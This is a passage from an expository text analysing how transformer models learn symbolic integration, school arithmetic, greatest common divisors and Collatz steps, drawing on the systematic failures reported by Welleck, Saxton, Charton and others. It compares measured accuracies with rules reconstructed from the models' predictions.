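| k₁ ln(k₂x) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
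| k₁x⁴² | 45.5 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| k₁ exp(k₂x) | 30.3 | 20.8 | 15.4 |
| k₁ sin(k₂x) | 29.7 | 19.6 | 6.6 |
| k₁ cos(k₂x) | 28.2 | 20.7 | 10.6 |
| k₁ tan(k₂x) | 24.2 | 17.4 | 13.9 |
| k · f | 16.3 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| (1/k) · f | 13.7 | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| f + eˣ | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| f + ln x | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

The model correctly integrated k₁ ln(k₂x) for all 1,000 pairs of constants. It would be unlikely to do this by adapting the answers to a few stored examples. This integral only requires copying the two constants into a template, which the model has evidently learned to do. It also halves k₁ without error when integrating k₁x. Integrating k₁ cos(k₂x) requires the coefficient k₁/k₂, and Welleck and colleagues conclude that the model has not fully learned to divide one coefficient by another.

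Their examples suggest that the difficulty is not quite one of division, since the model also fails when it only has to copy two numbers into a fraction. It correctly integrates 30 cos(39x) as (10/13) sin(39x), which requires reducing 30/39. But it gives (1/17) sin(83x) for 17 cos(83x) and sin(77x) for 34 cos(77x), where the correct coefficients, 17/83 and 34/77, can't be reduced. Almost all the functions k₁x⁴² also need no reduction, because only two of the constants from 1 to 99, 43 and 86, share a factor with 43. For the others, the answer is (k₁/43)x⁴³ with k₁ unchanged. Yet the rate of 45.5% corresponds to 45 failures among these 99 constants. For example, the model gives 8x⁴³ for 88x⁴² and x⁴³ + 1 for 53x⁴².

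Copying may be harder to learn for the cosine because the reference answers don't always keep the original numbers. SymPy reduces every fraction, so the reference answer for 30 cos(39x) contains 10 and 13 instead of 30 and 39. Two random numbers below 100 have a common factor about 39% of the time. The checker would accept 30/39, but the network is trained to output 10/13, so it has to learn when to copy and when to reduce. With the logarithm, it can always copy. The need to reduce fractions doesn't explain the failures on k₁x⁴², where it almost never arises. Rarity may matter more there, since 42nd powers are presumably much less common in the training data than multiples of x. Welleck and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

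The wrong answers usually have the right form. Welleck and colleagues print eight wrong answers for functions such as 17 cos(83x) or 17 cos(37x) − 49. In all eight, the model produces a sine with the correct argument and correctly integrates any added constant. Only the coefficient of the sine is wrong, and it is always 1 or a fraction such as 1/17. So the network has a partial rule that turns a cosine into a sine and copies its argument, but no reliable rule for the coefficient.

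The model also fails on some constant functions, whose integrals are the easiest of all. The integral of −33 is −33x. These are some of its answers:

| Function | Answer | Simplified answer | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| −104 | x² + 2x − (x + 25)² | −48x − 625 | −48 |
| −136 | x² − x(x + 130) + 2x | −128x | −128 |
| −33 | x² + x − (x + 16)² | −31x − 256 | −31 |

The model integrates −103 correctly, and two of its wrong answers are one symbol away from being right. Its answer for −136 would simplify to −136x if 130 were changed to 138. Its answer for −33 would simplify to −33x − 256 if +x were changed to −x, and this would be correct because an integral may include any added constant.

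Welleck and colleagues suggest that such long answers make it hard for the network to keep to the short rule that k integrates to kx. The long answers may come from backward generation. If the generator draws x² + x − (x + 16)² as an answer and the simplifier does not expand the square, the x terms cancel in the derivative and the training problem is −31. A network that learns from such pairs learns to produce the generator's long answers, which require arithmetic that the rule does not.

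A similar unnecessary step leads the model to integrate 2x⁴² + 22 incorrectly. The model puts both terms over the denominator 43, which requires multiplying 22 by 43. For 2x⁴² + 21 it correctly writes x(2x⁴² + 903)/43, since 21 × 43 is 903. For 2x⁴² + 22 it writes 2x(x⁴² + 469)/43, where 469 should be 11 × 43, or 473. Writing 22x as a separate term would have avoided the multiplication.

### A genetic search for failures

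Researchers who choose test problems by hand will only find the failures they think of. Welleck and colleagues therefore wrote a genetic algorithm, which imitates evolution by repeatedly altering a population and keeping the fittest members. Their program, SAGGA, works in rounds:

1. It starts from a few seed problems, such as 1, x, x + 1 and x² + x + 1.
2. It makes about 1,000 new problems by altering nodes in the expression trees of the seeds. For example, it may replace a number by another number, replace x by 5/x, or add a term such as 3x².
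3. The integration model answers each new problem, and SymPy checks the first answer.
4. The program gives each problem a fitness score. A solved problem gets 0, and an unsolved one gets 1 divided by its length, so short failures score highest.
5. Problems with a high enough score go into an archive.
6. The program sorts the new problems into ten groups by similarity and takes the fittest from each group as the next seeds. This keeps it from producing endless variants of one failure.

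The search stops when the archive contains 1,000 failures. A round takes about four minutes on one graphics processor, and most searches needed three or four rounds. Changing the alterations or the score changes which failures the search finds. When the program could only replace numbers by integers between −100 and 100, it found the constant functions and the variants of 2x⁴² + 22 described above.

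With fewer restrictions, the program found many failures with x in an exponent. The model integrates 30ˣ correctly but gives 132ˣ/(1 + ln 132) for 132ˣ, wrongly adding 1 to the denominator. It gives −50x² for −100xˣ, as if xˣ were x. The program also found a failure on sin(4x)/x. Neither this function nor xˣ has an elementary integral, so these two problems are not fair tests of integration. They confirm Davis's point that the model always gives an answer, but they give no evidence of how it solves the problems it was built for.

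The same objection applies to a search for failures near validation problems the model had solved. The model can integrate −x² + x + ln(4) tan x, but the search found that it fails when tan(17x²) replaces tan x. However, tan(17x²) has no elementary integral either, so this small change makes the problem unsolvable. The tests with changed constants are better evidence because every problem in them has a short elementary answer.

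The size of the archives is also weak evidence of how often the model fails. The program searches for failures, and by default it draws integers between −1,000 and 1,000, most of which are rare in training. Welleck and colleagues chose seeds such as 17 cos(83x) for the trigonometric search because their earlier tests had found problems with such functions. The percentages in the table of changed constants don't have this weakness, because those constants were random.

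### Sums of solved problems

To test addition, Welleck and colleagues collected functions that the model could integrate and drew 1,000 random sums of two, three and four of them. They used three collections. One contained functions from the tests with changed constants, such as 14 cos(58x). Another contained powers xᶜ and x^(1/c), with c up to 1,000. The last contained validation problems of at most 20 symbols, so that the sums would not be longer than the training problems. Since the model could solve every function separately, a system that integrates term by term would have a failure rate of zero. The actual rates in percent were:

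| Functions | Measure | Sum of two | Sum of three | Sum of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With coefficients | Fail@1 | 29.2 | 61.0 | 60.0 |
| With coefficients | Fail@50 | 8.6 | 23.8 | 23.1 |
| Powers | Fail@1 | 84.9 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| Powers | Fail@50 | 70.8 | 91.3 | 86.2 |
| Validation problems | Fail@1 | 15.0 | 43.6 | 79.2 |
| Validation problems | Fail@50 | 6.8 | 21.5 | 52.5 |

Take x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴. On its own, x²⁰⁹ gets the correct answer x²¹⁰/210, and x⁷⁶⁴ gets the correct answer x⁷⁶⁵/765. In each case, the network adds 1 to the exponent and writes the result twice. The integral of the sum is

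x²¹⁰/210 + x⁷⁶⁵/765,

but the model's best answer is x²⁰⁵/205. The derivative of this is x²⁰⁴, so the answer is a correct integral of a function that doesn't appear in the problem. It follows the pattern of the power rule, with the same number in the exponent and the denominator, but one term is missing and the other has the wrong exponent. A network that integrated each term and joined the results could not make this mistake.

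Yet the network can usually handle sums. When eˣ is added to a validation problem it has solved, it fails in only 3.3% of cases. For 4ˣ + x⁴⁶⁵ + 1, it gives x⁴⁶⁶/466 + x + eˣ, which integrates x⁴⁶⁵ and 1 correctly but not 4ˣ. The network seems to have a rule for addition that works with familiar terms but fails with unusual ones.

The high failure rates for powers are largely due to unusual numbers, since about nine in ten of the values of c are above 100. The validation problems are a fairer test because they come from the training distribution. Sums of two such problems fail 15.0% of the time. If each term failed independently, the rate would be about 22% for three terms and 28% for four. The actual rates are 43.6% and 79.2%, so either the terms interfere with each other or larger sums are harder for some other reason. The limit of 20 symbols keeps the sums within the usual length, but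 a sum of four may still contain more functions and operators than the 15 in the expressions used to generate the training data.

### Longer problems and larger numbers

The number of functions and operators does matter. Welleck and colleagues ran Lample and Charton's own generator with a higher limit and found these failure rates in percent:

| Functions and operators | Fail@1 | Fail@10 |
|---|---|---|
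| 1 to 15 (as in training) | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.7 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 17.2 | 7.2 |
| 30 | 37.1 | 24.4 |
| 35 | 59.2 | 49.0 |

The model can handle somewhat larger problems than it was trained on, and its first answer is correct on nearly 90% of problems of size 20. Its errors on such long problems are weak evidence that it hasn't learned a general procedure. The failure on −33 is much stronger evidence.

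Welleck and colleagues counted the integers in 200,000 training sequences. Of the positive ones, 99.4% were below 100, 0.2% were between 100 and 200, and 0.096% were between 1,000 and 2,000. They then tested the simple functions with increasingly large coefficients. The model still did well on k₁x and k₁ ln(k₂x), but its failure rate on the exponential and trigonometric functions rose to nearly 100%. The rule for logarithms therefore extends to numbers the network has rarely seen, as expected if it copies digits. When the network has to find a new coefficient, it depends on having seen similar numbers. Because the same rare numbers appear in both kinds of problem, this contrast is good evidence that the network has learned partial rules.

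### Errors of the model and errors of the search

A wrong first answer can have two causes. In a model error, the network gives a wrong answer a higher probability than any correct one. In a search error, a correct answer has the highest probability but beam search drops it, perhaps because its first few symbols had low probabilities. A better search would fix search errors but not model errors.

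To tell them apart, Welleck and colleagues kept 500 candidates for each of the simple functions. When none of the 500 was correct, the top candidate had an average probability of 94%, and all 500 together had 99.4%. Any correct answer outside the list must share the remaining 0.6%, so the network can't have ranked it first. When the list contained a correct answer, it was often near the bottom, and the 500th candidate had an average probability of about 4 in a million. The top candidate's average probability was about 92% in these cases, so high confidence doesn't show that the network can solve the problem.

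In 91.6% of the ordinary forward validation problems where the network's first answer was wrong, it gave the reference answer a lower probability than its own. Better search could therefore have found the reference answer in at most 8.4% of these cases. This comparison doesn't count correct answers written in other ways, but it is consistent with the results on simple functions.

Checking more candidates hides the model's errors without removing them. With 500 candidates, the failure rate falls from about 30% to 3% for exponentials, to 3.7% for tangents and to 0.1% for cosines. Someone who saw only the cosine figure would think the model had mastered k₁ cos(k₂x), although its first answer is often wrong. If the network writes the right sine for the integral with hundreds of different coefficients, one may be correct even if the network has no rule for choosing it.

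Even with fifty candidates, the failure rate for sums of two powers only falls from 84.9% to 70.8%. Welleck and colleagues write that it stays above 90%, but in their results this is true only for sums of three. Checking the candidates also takes time. SymPy needed about five minutes to check 3,000 sums of powers with one candidate each, and more than two hours with fifty. Drawing answers at random according to their probabilities is no better, since 500 draws produced only 14 different answers for exponentials.

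All these results come from a single trained network, and a second training run might have failed on different constants. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021) reports large differences between training runs for transformers that learned addition and subtraction on numbers of up to 50 digits and were tested on 60 digits. Accuracy changed by 20 to 40 percentage points when only the random seed for the training data changed. The largest model succeeded on almost all the tasks, while smaller ones failed more often. The exact failure rates of the integration model may therefore be partly accidental, but networks trained on other mathematics fail in similar ways.

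### School mathematics

Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues published a generator for school mathematics problems in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019), a few months before Lample and Charton's work. It produces questions and answers as plain text, such as "Calculate -841880142.544 + 411127." Its modules cover algebra, arithmetic, calculus, probability and other areas, and each has two million training questions. An answer counts as correct only if every character matches.

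Saxton and colleagues built two kinds of test. The interpolation tests contain new questions of the same kinds as in training. To keep them new, the generator limits the probability of any test question to 10⁻⁸. With 2 × 10⁶ training questions in a module, the chance that a given test question appeared in training is at most 10⁻⁸ × 2 × 10⁶, or 2%. The extrapolation tests go beyond the training range, with larger numbers, more numbers to add or sort, or more letters to draw from a bag in a probability question.

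The transformer correctly answered 76% of the interpolation questions and 50% of the extrapolation questions. The best of the older recurrent networks reached 58% and 43%. The interpolation and extrapolation averages cover different topics, so the gap between them only partly reflects the difficulty of extrapolation. The extrapolation tests consist of 15 modules, six of them in arithmetic, and include no calculus. The results for individual modules are more informative.

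Accuracy fell most sharply on adding and subtracting several numbers. The transformer scored at least 90% with as many numbers as in training, but Saxton and colleagues report that the models failed completely when there were more. The models still did well at adding and subtracting larger numbers, rounding larger numbers and comparing more numbers. Larger numbers also make a question longer, so length alone can't explain the failure. Saxton and colleagues suspect that the network combines all the numbers in parallel instead of keeping a running total, and so has no step it can repeat for extra numbers.

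A test within the training range, which included sums of up to ten numbers, supports this. The transformer correctly added seven numbers of up to three digits, −34 + 53 − 936 − 297 + 162 − 242 − 128. It also added 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 correctly, but it still answered 6 when a seventh 1 was added, and it got longer rows wrong too. Someone keeping a running total would find the row of ones easier. Saxton and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the network relies on differences between the numbers to keep its partial sums in order.

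Even without extrapolation, the transformer scored only about 50% on mixed arithmetic with brackets, compared with at least 90% both on addition and subtraction and on multiplication and division. The answers have the same range of sizes in all three modules, so size doesn't explain the gap. A mixed expression such as (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) requires intermediate results, and Saxton and colleagues conclude that the models learned "relatively shallow tricks" instead of an algorithm. Removing the full stop from "Calculate 17 * 4." changed one transformer's answer from 68 to 69.

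### Attempts at repair

Researchers have tried to fix such failures by changing the network, training it on other data first, and passing exact calculations to other software.

In *Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*, Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues (2019) changed the attention mechanism. An ordinary transformer adds up the information each symbol receives from other symbols, which can blur the difference between (a/b)/(c/d) and (a/d)/(c/b). Their version multiplies each piece of information by a learned code for its role, such as "denominator". On Saxton and colleagues' tests, this raised accuracy from 79.5 to 81.9% on interpolation and from 53.3 to 54.7% on extrapolation. The network learned different roles for numerators and denominators, but this hardly helped with larger problems.

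Changes aimed at a single task have done better. *Position as Probability* (2025) lists several for addition, including Abacus embeddings, which encode each digit's place within its number. It reports that a model using them reached 97.9% accuracy on 100-digit sums after training on 20 digits. Transformers therefore do not inherently fail on longer numbers. But the researchers who designed the embeddings supplied part of the procedure, since lining up the digits is the first step of addition on paper.

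Noorbakhsh, Sulaiman and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Language Models are Symbolic Mathematics Solvers too!*, started with a transformer that had already learned to translate English into Romanian, and then trained it on a million integration problems. They compared it with a network that learned integration from scratch on the same number of problems. These are the percentages of first answers that were correct when the test problems came from a different generator:

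| Training data | Test data | From scratch | After translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Backward | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Forward | By parts | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Backward | Forward | 9.3 | 12.8 |
| Backward | By parts | 17.6 | 24.0 |
| By parts | Forward | 28.7 | 30.5 |
| By parts | Backward | 20.5 | 35.0 |

Noorbakhsh and colleagues conclude that their model generalizes better. It scores higher in all six cases, but only one gain is large, and the model still fails to transfer between forward and backward data. Translation also raised accuracy on new problems from the same generator, from 79.4% to 87.4% for forward data and from 83.4% to 92.2% for backward data. So some of the gains may simply come from learning more from a million examples.

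Handing the calculation to a program helps much more. *Enhancing Neural Mathematical Reasoning by Abductive Combination with Symbolic Library* (2022) describes a system that searches for short programs and runs them with a library of mathematical functions. The paper reports that accuracy on Saxton and colleagues' extrapolation tests rose from 50.5% to 73.4% for an ordinary transformer and from 52.0% to 77.3% for Schlag and colleagues' version. Interpolation accuracy rose less, from 76.4% to 87.9% and from 79.8% to 88.5%.

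For integration, Sharma, Nagpal and Balın (2023), in *SIRD*, trained a transformer to predict only the next rule, which SymPy then applies. The network correctly predicted splitting a sum into its terms in 99.99% of 82,832 cases. This is easy because such a problem starts with a plus sign in prefix notation, but it suggests that the integration model's errors on sums come from writing out several integrals, not from failing to identify the sum. When the reference rule was substitution, the network predicted it only 57% of the time, although other rules may also have worked. With the network, SymPy's routine solved 95.9% of 7,000 forward problems, compared with 95.5% without it, and tried about a sixth as many branches.

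Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev (2024), in *AlphaIntegrator*, later repeated some of Welleck and colleagues' tests. Their network reads the current expression and chooses a part of it, a rule to apply there and any settings the rule needs, such as the substitution y = log x. A symbolic engine applies the rule and returns the new expression. This repeats until no integral sign is left. The network learned from 42.5 million steps that SymPy had used to solve 4.9 million problems. The system solved 87.3% of 10,000 new problems, and SymPy's step-by-step integrator solved 83.3%.

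Here are its failure rates with changed constants, in percent, next to those of the 2019 model:

| Problem | 2019 model, Fail@10 | AlphaIntegrator, Fail@5 |
|---|---|---|
| k₁x⁴² | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| k₁ exp(k₂x) | 20.8 | 6.2 |
| k₁ sin(k₂x) | 19.6 | 0.2 |
| k₁ cos(k₂x) | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| k₁ tan(k₂x) | 17.4 | 14.1 |
| k · f | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| (1/k) · f | 12.0 | 0.2 |

The comparison is not exact. Ünsal and colleagues report using constants from 1 to 50, while the figures for the 2019 model come from Welleck and colleagues, who used constants up to 100. AlphaIntegrator also chooses among five candidates at every step, whereas the 2019 model has ten attempts at the whole answer. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain a fall from 20.7% to zero. Ünsal and colleagues attribute the improvement to the engine, which does all the arithmetic, so the network only has to recognise a pattern, copy part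 of the expression and choose a rule.

This fits the wrong answers of the 2019 model, in which the sine was right and the coefficient wrong. It doesn't prove that the earlier network would have chosen the right steps, since AlphaIntegrator is a different network with different training. Results for the tangent hardly improved, perhaps because the engine has no single rule for it and must rewrite tan x as sin x/cos x before substituting. The engine has a rule that splits sums, which should prevent errors like the one on x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴, but Ünsal and colleagues did not repeat the tests on sums.

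## Rules reconstructed from predictions: common divisors and Collatz steps

Welleck and colleagues changed constants in test problems and found one rule that the integration model follows reliably, the template for k₁ ln(k₂x). Nobody could reconstruct all of the model's rules this way, because integration has too many techniques and no complete list of problem classes. Charton has since applied a more thorough method to two arithmetic tasks that mathematicians understand completely. He trains a network, sorts the test problems into classes that the theory distinguishes, and records the network's answers in each class, right or wrong. If the answers follow a pattern, he can state a rule that would produce them, then compare the score the rule implies with the measured score. This method needs only inputs and outputs, unlike the search for circuits in a network's weights.

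### Three rules for the greatest common divisor

The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. Euclid's algorithm finds it by repeated division. For example, dividing 160 by 120 leaves a remainder of 40, and dividing 120 by 40 leaves none, so the greatest common divisor of 160 and 120 is 40. The algorithm works for every pair of whole numbers.

In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained four-layer transformers on random pairs of numbers up to a million. There are 10¹² such pairs, so hardly any test pair can have appeared in training. The models received each number as a string of digits in some base. In base 30, for example, 160 has the two digits 5 and 10, because 5 × 30 + 10 = 160.

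Charton tested each model on two sets of 100,000 pairs. One contained random pairs, most of which have a small common divisor. The other contained about 1,000 pairs for each divisor from 1 to 100. In base 420, the best of the 20 bases he compared first, the model was right on 96.8% of the random pairs but could find only 38 of the 100 divisors. It scored well on random pairs because it could find the most common divisors. The most common one it misses, 11, occurs in only one random pair in 200.

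Three rules describe what the models answer:

1. Almost all pairs with the same greatest common divisor k get the same answer.
2. The answer is correct only if k is a product of primes that divide the base.
3. For any other k, the model answers with the largest divisor of k that it can get right.

In base 10, for example, the model gets 13 divisors right. These are the products up to 100 of one number from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and one from 1, 5 and 25. It answers 5 when the true divisor is 15, 4 when it is 36, and 1 when it is 21. In Charton's tests, it gave these answers in nearly 100% of cases, so its errors are systematic.

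The final digits of the two numbers are enough to follow the rules. Since 10 is a multiple of 2 and 5, the last digit of a number determines whether 2 or 5 divides it. The last two digits determine whether 4 or 25 does, and the last three whether 8 does. In the example of 160 and 120, both numbers end in 0, so 10 divides both. Their last two digits, 60 and 20, are multiples of 20, so 20 also divides both. Seeing that 40 does too takes all three digits. Final digits don't determine whether 3 or 7 divides a number. Both 21 and 121 end in 21, but 3 and 7 divide only 21.

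In base 2, the same test amounts to counting the zeros at the end of each number. 8 and 12 are written 1000 and 1100, which end in three and two zeros. The smaller count is two, so the answer is 2², or 4. For 7 and 14, written 111 and 1110, the first number has no final zero, so the model answers 1 instead of 7.

Charton writes that the models learn only tests that need at most two final digits. This is true of the models using bases 210 and 420, but his base-10 model also learned to recognise 16, which takes four digits.

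The order in which the model learned divisors supports the explanation by digits. Charton's base-30 model first learned 17 divisors, such as 4, 9 and 45. It then learned 25 around epoch 50, 8 around epoch 220 and 27 at epoch 660 (an epoch is 300,000 examples). As a common divisor, 8 is about ten times as frequent as 25, so the model would have learned 8 first if frequency determined the order. But in base 30, testing for divisibility by 8 requires the last three digits, and testing for 25 requires only the last two.

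The model also learned new divisors in groups. It learned 50, 75 and 100 together with 25, and 24, 40 and 72 together with 8. A network that combined a new test for 8 with its existing tests for 3, 5 and 9 would learn 24, 40 and 72 at the same time as 8, whereas storing a separate answer for each kind of pair would not explain the grouping.

### Deriving the score from the rules

The chance that two large random numbers have the greatest common divisor k is 6/(π²k²). This gives about 61% for k = 1, 15% for k = 2 and 7% for k = 3. A model that recognises every product of 2, 3 and 5 is right whenever k has no other prime factor. To find its accuracy, one adds up the chances of all such k:

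6/π² × (1 + 1/2² + 1/4² + …) × (1 + 1/3² + 1/9² + …) × (1 + 1/5² + 1/25² + …)

Multiplying out the brackets produces 1/k² exactly once for each product k of powers of 2, 3 and 5. The three brackets add up to 4/3, 9/8 and 25/24, so the accuracy is

0.608 × 4/3 × 9/8 × 25/24 = 0.950.

Charton measured 94.7% for base 30. The same calculation works for other bases:

| Base | Primes that divide it | Accuracy implied by the rules (%) | Measured accuracy (%) | Correct divisors up to 100 |
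|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 81.1 | 81.6 | 7 |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 13 |
| 15 | 3, 5 | 71.2 | 71.7 | 9 |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 95.0 | 94.7 | 27 |
| 31 | 31 | 60.9 | 61.3 | 2 |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 38 |

Charton's own predictions, such as 88.6% for base 10 and 80.3% for base 15, are less accurate for bases with several prime factors. His formula wrongly multiplies the chances of failure for the separate primes. With the correct formula, the rules agree with his measurements to within about half a percentage point for all six bases in the table. The rules imply 97.0% for base 210, above the measured 95.5%, but its model never learned to recognise 8, and leaving out all multiples of 8 lowers the implied accuracy to 95.5%. His data thus support his explanation better than the paper suggests.

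A larger network doesn't learn better rules. In base 30, a network with 300,000 weights scored 93.3%, and one with 714 million scored 93.4%. In base 31, every size scored about 61%, roughly what a program would get by always answering 1. Older recurrent networks got similar results. The base affects accuracy far more than the network's size or design, even though it has nothing to do with the mathematical problem.

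### Primes learned late

With large bases and long training, some models learned divisors that final digits can't reveal. In base 1000, one model recognised 13 divisors by epoch 84 and then stopped improving for about 100 epochs. Its accuracy on pairs with divisor 3 then rose from 0.2% at epoch 188 to 93% five epochs later. By epoch 220, it had combined 3 with its earlier divisors and recognised 22 in all.

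Researchers use the term "grokking" for sudden success after a long standstill. It originally described networks that memorise their training examples and generalise much later. Charton points out that his networks had nothing to memorise, since they saw new examples throughout.

The score formula also works for these jumps. The prime factors of 2023 are 7 and 17, and a base-2023 model that recognises only 1, 7, 17 and their products should score 62%, rising to 91% after it also learns 2, 3 and 4. Charton reports a rise from 63% to 91%.

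Changing the training data helped much more than enlarging the network. When numbers up to a million are equally likely, 90% of them are above 100,000, and the training data almost never includes an easy pair like 6 and 9. Charton therefore drew the numbers from a log-uniform distribution, in which one-digit numbers are as common as six-digit ones. Both numbers are below 100 in 11% of the resulting training pairs. The test pairs did not change. In base 10, the number of divisors the network predicted correctly rose from 13 to 48, and in base 2401 it reached 73, with an accuracy of 99.1%. Charton compares the small pairs to the multiplication tables that children learn by heart, though he does not test whether the networks memorise them.

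He then made large common divisors more frequent in training as well, giving divisor k a probability proportional to 1/k instead of 1/k². This raised the best result to 91 of the first 100 divisors, all but the nine primes from 59 to 97. In base 1000, the number of correct divisors rose from 71 to 91, but accuracy on random pairs fell from 99.1 to 97.9%. In base 2, accuracy fell from 94.4 to 16.5%, because the training data now contained too few pairs with divisor 1 for the network to learn that case.

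When Charton rebalanced only the common divisors, the base-30 model learned 29 and 31 rather than small primes like 7. He calls this counter-intuitive, but a possible reason is that 29 and 31 have simpler divisibility tests in base 30 than 7 does. Dividing 30 by 29 leaves 1, so 29 divides a number exactly when it divides the sum of its base-30 digits. For example, 58 has the digits 1 and 28, which add up to 29. The test for 31 alternately adds and subtracts the digits. These are the base-30 versions of the familiar tests for 9 and 11 in base 10. Charton doesn't check whether the network uses them.

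### The same rule with a different score

Making all common divisors from 1 to 100 equally frequent in training caused accuracy to change abruptly. In base 10, accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% after epoch 266 to 6% after epoch 267 and 4% after epoch 268. The network could still tell pairs apart, and at all three points it treated pairs with no common factor of 2 or 5 as one group. Its prediction for that whole group changed from 1 at epoch 266 to either 11 or 19 at epoch 267, and to 73 at epoch 268. Since 61% of random pairs have the greatest common divisor 1, accuracy depends mostly on the prediction for this group.

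The training frequencies explain the behaviour. In this group, the true divisor may be 1, 3, 7, 9, 11 and so on. If these are equally common in training, no answer is better than another, and the network's choice drifts. With ordinary random pairs, 1 is by far the most common, so the network settles on 1. The third of Charton's rules thus combines a valid mathematical step, sorting pairs by whether 2 or 5 divides both numbers, with a guess, the smallest possible divisor in each group, that is usually right because the generator produces that divisor most often.

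Charton concludes that the models learn a kind of sieve, sorting pairs by one prime after another. He predicts that "eventually, all GCD will be learned this way," but has not shown it. The most successful models, trained with equally frequent divisors in large bases, learned 99 of the first 100. Each new prime took more training, and two numbers below a million can share a prime factor with as many as six digits, whereas Euclid's algorithm works the same way for large primes as for small ones.

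The study is also relevant to the integration model's trouble with fractions, since reducing a fraction means dividing both numbers by their greatest common divisor. Charton trained networks to reduce fractions, and none got more than 0.21% right. His numerators and denominators were much larger than those the integration model had trouble with, which were below 100, so the two tasks are not equally hard. Still, the result makes it plausible that a network can learn to integrate a cosine without learning to reduce its coefficient.

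### The long Collatz step

Few answers are common in a greatest common divisor task, so a model mostly has to sort the inputs into groups. Charton's next task, which uses the Collatz rule, also requires a calculation for each input. The rule turns an even number n into n/2 and an odd number n into (3n + 1)/2. Lothar Collatz conjectured in 1937 that repeating the rule always leads to 1. The conjecture is still open, according to ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents work on mathematical problems.

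Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, combined several of these steps into one task, which they call the long Collatz step. It starts from an odd number. One applies (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, and then halves until the result is odd again. Two examples are

- 9 → 14 → 7, with one upward step and one halving;
- 7 → 11 → 17 → 26 → 13, with three upward steps and one halving.

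So the network should output 7 for the input 9, and 13 for the input 7. A program would do this with two loops, the first repeating one instruction until the result is even and the second repeating another until it is odd. The network has to produce the final number without writing down the steps in between.

Let k be the number of upward steps and k′ the number of halvings. An upward step turns n + 1 into 3(n + 1)/2, so it replaces a factor of 2 in n + 1 by a factor of 3. The upward steps end when no factor of 2 is left. For n = 7, n + 1 is 2³ and k is 3. For n = 9, n + 1 is 2 × 5 and k is 1. The result of the whole long step is

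((3/2)ᵏ(n + 1) − 1) / 2^k′.

For n = 7, this is (27/8 × 8 − 1)/2 = 13.

The hard part is finding k and k′, which determine the formula to apply, and the rest is simple arithmetic. If k and k′ are both 1, the answer is (3n + 1)/4. If k = 2 and k′ = 1, it is (9n + 5)/8, and if k = 3 and k′ = 1, it is (27n + 19)/16.

The binary form of n contains this information. The number of 1s at its end is k, so k is 3 for 7 (binary 111) and 1 for 9 (binary 1001). Charton and Narayanan prove that the final binary digits also determine k′ for all odd numbers. For example, a number that ends in 001 has k = k′ = 1. It has the form 8p + 1, so the upward step gives 12p + 2, which is even, and halving gives 6p + 1, which is odd. In general, the last k + k′ + 1 binary digits identify the pair (k, k′), and the chance that a random odd number has this pair is 1/2^(k+k′).

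### Accuracy in fixed steps

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 transformers, one for each base from 2 to 57, on 300 million examples each. The inputs were odd numbers up to 10¹², so each model was trained on less than 0.1% of the possible inputs. Accuracy reached 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32, but only 25% in base 3. It was higher in even bases than in odd ones, and reached at least 88% in almost all even bases.

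The accuracy rose in sudden jumps during training, and the levels between the jumps were the same in every base. The frequencies of the pairs (k, k′) explain these levels. A quarter of all odd numbers end in 001 in binary, because 001, 011, 101 and 111 are equally common. A model that gives the answer (3n + 1)/4 to every input is therefore right 25% of the time. The next pair is k = 2 and k′ = 1. Its numbers end in 1011 and make up an eighth of all odd numbers, which brings the total to 37.5%. Later levels follow in the same way:

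| Pairs (k, k′) learned | Accuracy implied (%) | Measured accuracy (%) | Bases that ended at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 25.0 | 24.8 | 3 |
| also (2, 1) | 37.5 | 37.3 | 11 |
| also (1, 2) and (3, 1) | 56.3 | 55.4–56.9 | 5, 13, 19, 29, 35, 37, 53, 55 |
| also (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) | 71.9 | 70.2–71.7 | 7, 21, 23, 25, 27, 31, 39, 41, 47, 49, 51 |

Different sets of pairs could add up to similar totals, so Charton and Narayanan also checked each class separately. The base-11 model was right on at least 96.6% of the numbers ending in 001 or 1011, and on less than 1% of all others. The same classes were easy in different bases. The models for bases 15 and 17 both scored about 81%. On the same 100,000 inputs, they were both right on 80,997 and both wrong on 16,955, so they disagreed on about 2%.

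The models that scored 99.7% had a higher limit of the same kind. The base-32 model failed on every number with more than nine upward steps. One number in 2⁹ is like this, so a test of 100,000 should contain about 195 of them. The actual test contained 212, which made up most of the model's 265 errors. A model that can handle nine upward steps but not ten should therefore still get a near-perfect score.

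### Right arithmetic with the wrong loop length

Errors in the odd bases were often exactly 2, 4 or 8 times the correct answer. The model in base 27, for example, had learned up to three halvings for k = 1, two for k = 2, and one for k = 3 and k = 4. When a number needed more halvings, the model stopped at the largest number it had learned. Take n = 53. The correct calculation is

53 → 80 → 40 → 20 → 10 → 5,

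with one upward step and four halvings. Three halvings would give 10, which is twice the correct answer.

The reconstructed rule also predicts how often these errors occur. Numbers with k = 1 and at least four halvings make up 1/16 of the inputs, as do those with k = 2 and at least three halvings, and those with k = 3 and at least two. Numbers with k = 4 and at least two halvings make up 1/32. The total is 7/32, or 21.9%. In the test, 21.6% of the base-27 model's answers were wrong by exactly a power of two. This agreement is strong evidence for the rule, because the prediction uses only the list of learned pairs, not the errors.

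For numbers with more upward steps than a model had learned, the model usually gave the result for the largest number of upward steps it had learned and a single halving. This accounted for 80 to 95% of the errors on such numbers, depending on the base.

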